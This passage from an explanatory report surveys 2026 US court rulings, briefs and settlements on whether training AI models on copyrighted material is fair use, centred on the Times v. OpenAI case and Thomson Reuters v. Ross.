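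Fischer and Flynn report that such statements are not binding but can carry significant weight. The way the department produced this one may reduce that weight. According to their sources, the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, the two agencies that know most about the subject. The filing made claims about competition but, unlike many such statements, had no signatures from career antitrust lawyers. Both offices declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond.

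None of this makes the legal reasoning wrong. But Stein faces conflicting views from within the federal government, because the Copyright Office endorsed market dilution in its 2025 report. The department told him not to defer to the Office, citing *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than simply accept an agency's reading. Under the same principle, Stein does not have to defer to the Justice Department either.

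Of the 52 outside briefs that Albanese counted at the end of October, 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral. The Copyright Alliance, the RIAA and SAG-AFTRA supported the plaintiffs, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge and library associations supported the companies. OpenAI published extracts from 20 submissions that Rijo describes as "backing fair use", and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". One extract came from Sag, whose brief Hendrix lists as supporting neither party.

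### The appeal in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Copyright owners had their best result of the year on 29 September. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

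Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, includes headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross used material derived from the headnotes to train a search tool. A lawyer could type in a question and get relevant passages from court opinions, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains. Ross has since gone out of business.

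The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) disputes both holdings. The group thinks the court was wrong about the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule is a hard case under that doctrine, though few novels or songs would be.

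Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists the main differences from the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic:

- Ross's tool did not generate text.
- Headnotes involve relatively little creativity.
- Ross competed more directly with the company whose material it used.

Direct competition helped Thomson Reuters's case, and a novelist suing a chatbot company would find it harder to show. But copying a novel is harder to excuse than copying a dry legal summary, so the novelist would have the stronger case on that factor.

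The appeals judges tried to limit their decision by calling the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressing that it did not involve generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately. On the creators' side, Madigan (2026) argues that the fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

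He has a point about market harm, because Ross showed its users passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, not Westlaw's headnotes. Under the Justice Department's approach, competition from a product that shows users none of the protected text should not count as market harm. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Ross had told the appeals court about the department's brief, and that Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not support Ross's defence. The court ruled against Ross four weeks after the department filed. The department could answer that Ross lost because its purpose was too close to Westlaw's, whereas a chatbot's purpose is new. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* records that Ross's lawyer had conceded at the June hearing that the two products were "at some level" the same to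 a user.

The ruling could matter most for licence fees. When Judge Bibas ruled against Ross in 2025, he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such harm a few months later. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reads the appeals court as holding that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. Such a rule would be close to the Copyright Office's view of lost fees, and much better for the campaign than the 2025 rulings on chatbots. But this is a very broad reading of a decision that the judges presented as ordinary, and courts in New York and California do not have to follow the Third Circuit.

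### Other rulings and settlements of the year

In April, the same appeals court had issued a ruling that pleased AI companies. UpCodes runs a website that republishes building codes, including technical standards that ASTM, a private body, wrote and governments later adopted as law. ASTM asked for an order to stop the copying during its suit. The court refused, finding that UpCodes was probably making fair use of the standards even though it copied them word for word, because its purpose was to tell people what the law is. ASTM had also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market, according to Sterne Kessler.

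AI companies welcomed the decision, but Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, warned that it may not be easy to apply to AI. People need to be able to read a building code because builders have to obey it, and that reason doesn't apply to a novel.

The Supreme Court also made copyright harder to enforce. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that the Court limited when internet providers are liable for contributing to their customers' copyright infringement. If lower courts extend that limit to AI companies, a copyright owner will have more trouble holding OpenAI liable when a user asks ChatGPT for a copy of the owner's work. The owner would have to argue that OpenAI itself made the copy.

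Settlements don't include a ruling on the law, so they bind only the parties. The Anthropic settlement, which won final approval in July, remains the most important of the year. In the music cases, one of the three major record companies had settled with Suno and two had settled with Udio by the end of August, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's litigation map (2026). The remaining claims could still produce a ruling on whether song generators need a licence.

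| Development in 2026 | Demand for licensing | Demand for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| UpCodes ruling (April) | Little effect, because the texts had become law | Owners need evidence of market harm even when someone copies them word for word |
| Supreme Court ruling on internet providers | No direct effect | May protect AI companies from liability for what their users do |
| Anthropic settlement (approved in July) | No licence for future training | Makes piracy very expensive |
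| Justice Department brief (September) | Opposes a general duty to license text for training | Leaves room for suits over infringing outputs and does not defend piracy |
| Ross ruling (September) | Helps owners whose material a direct competitor uses | Gives owners their first appellate win on AI training |

### What Judge Stein's ruling could change

If Stein accepts the department's argument, publishers in these cases will lose their main way to make OpenAI pay for training. They could still pursue any claims over piracy, or over outputs that reproduce their articles, that survived his earlier orders narrowing the case.

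A ruling for the plaintiffs would be the first to reject fair use for training a chatbot, and its effect on other copyright owners would depend on the reason. If Stein relied on dilution, other owners would need evidence that AI was displacing works like theirs, which is expensive to collect. If he counted lost licence fees, owners in fields with an active licensing market would have an easier case. He could also decide that the facts are too disputed to resolve without a trial.

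The losing side will almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit. If that court and the Third Circuit disagree about market harm, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the question.

Copyright owners are still suing in the meantime. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) lists eight new AI copyright suits from that month. Some plaintiffs are also trying claims that depend less on fair use. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October and alleged, according to Mills, that it had bypassed technical protections on their material. US law treats bypassing such protections as a separate offence from copying the material, so a developer that wins on fair use may still be liable for the bypassing.
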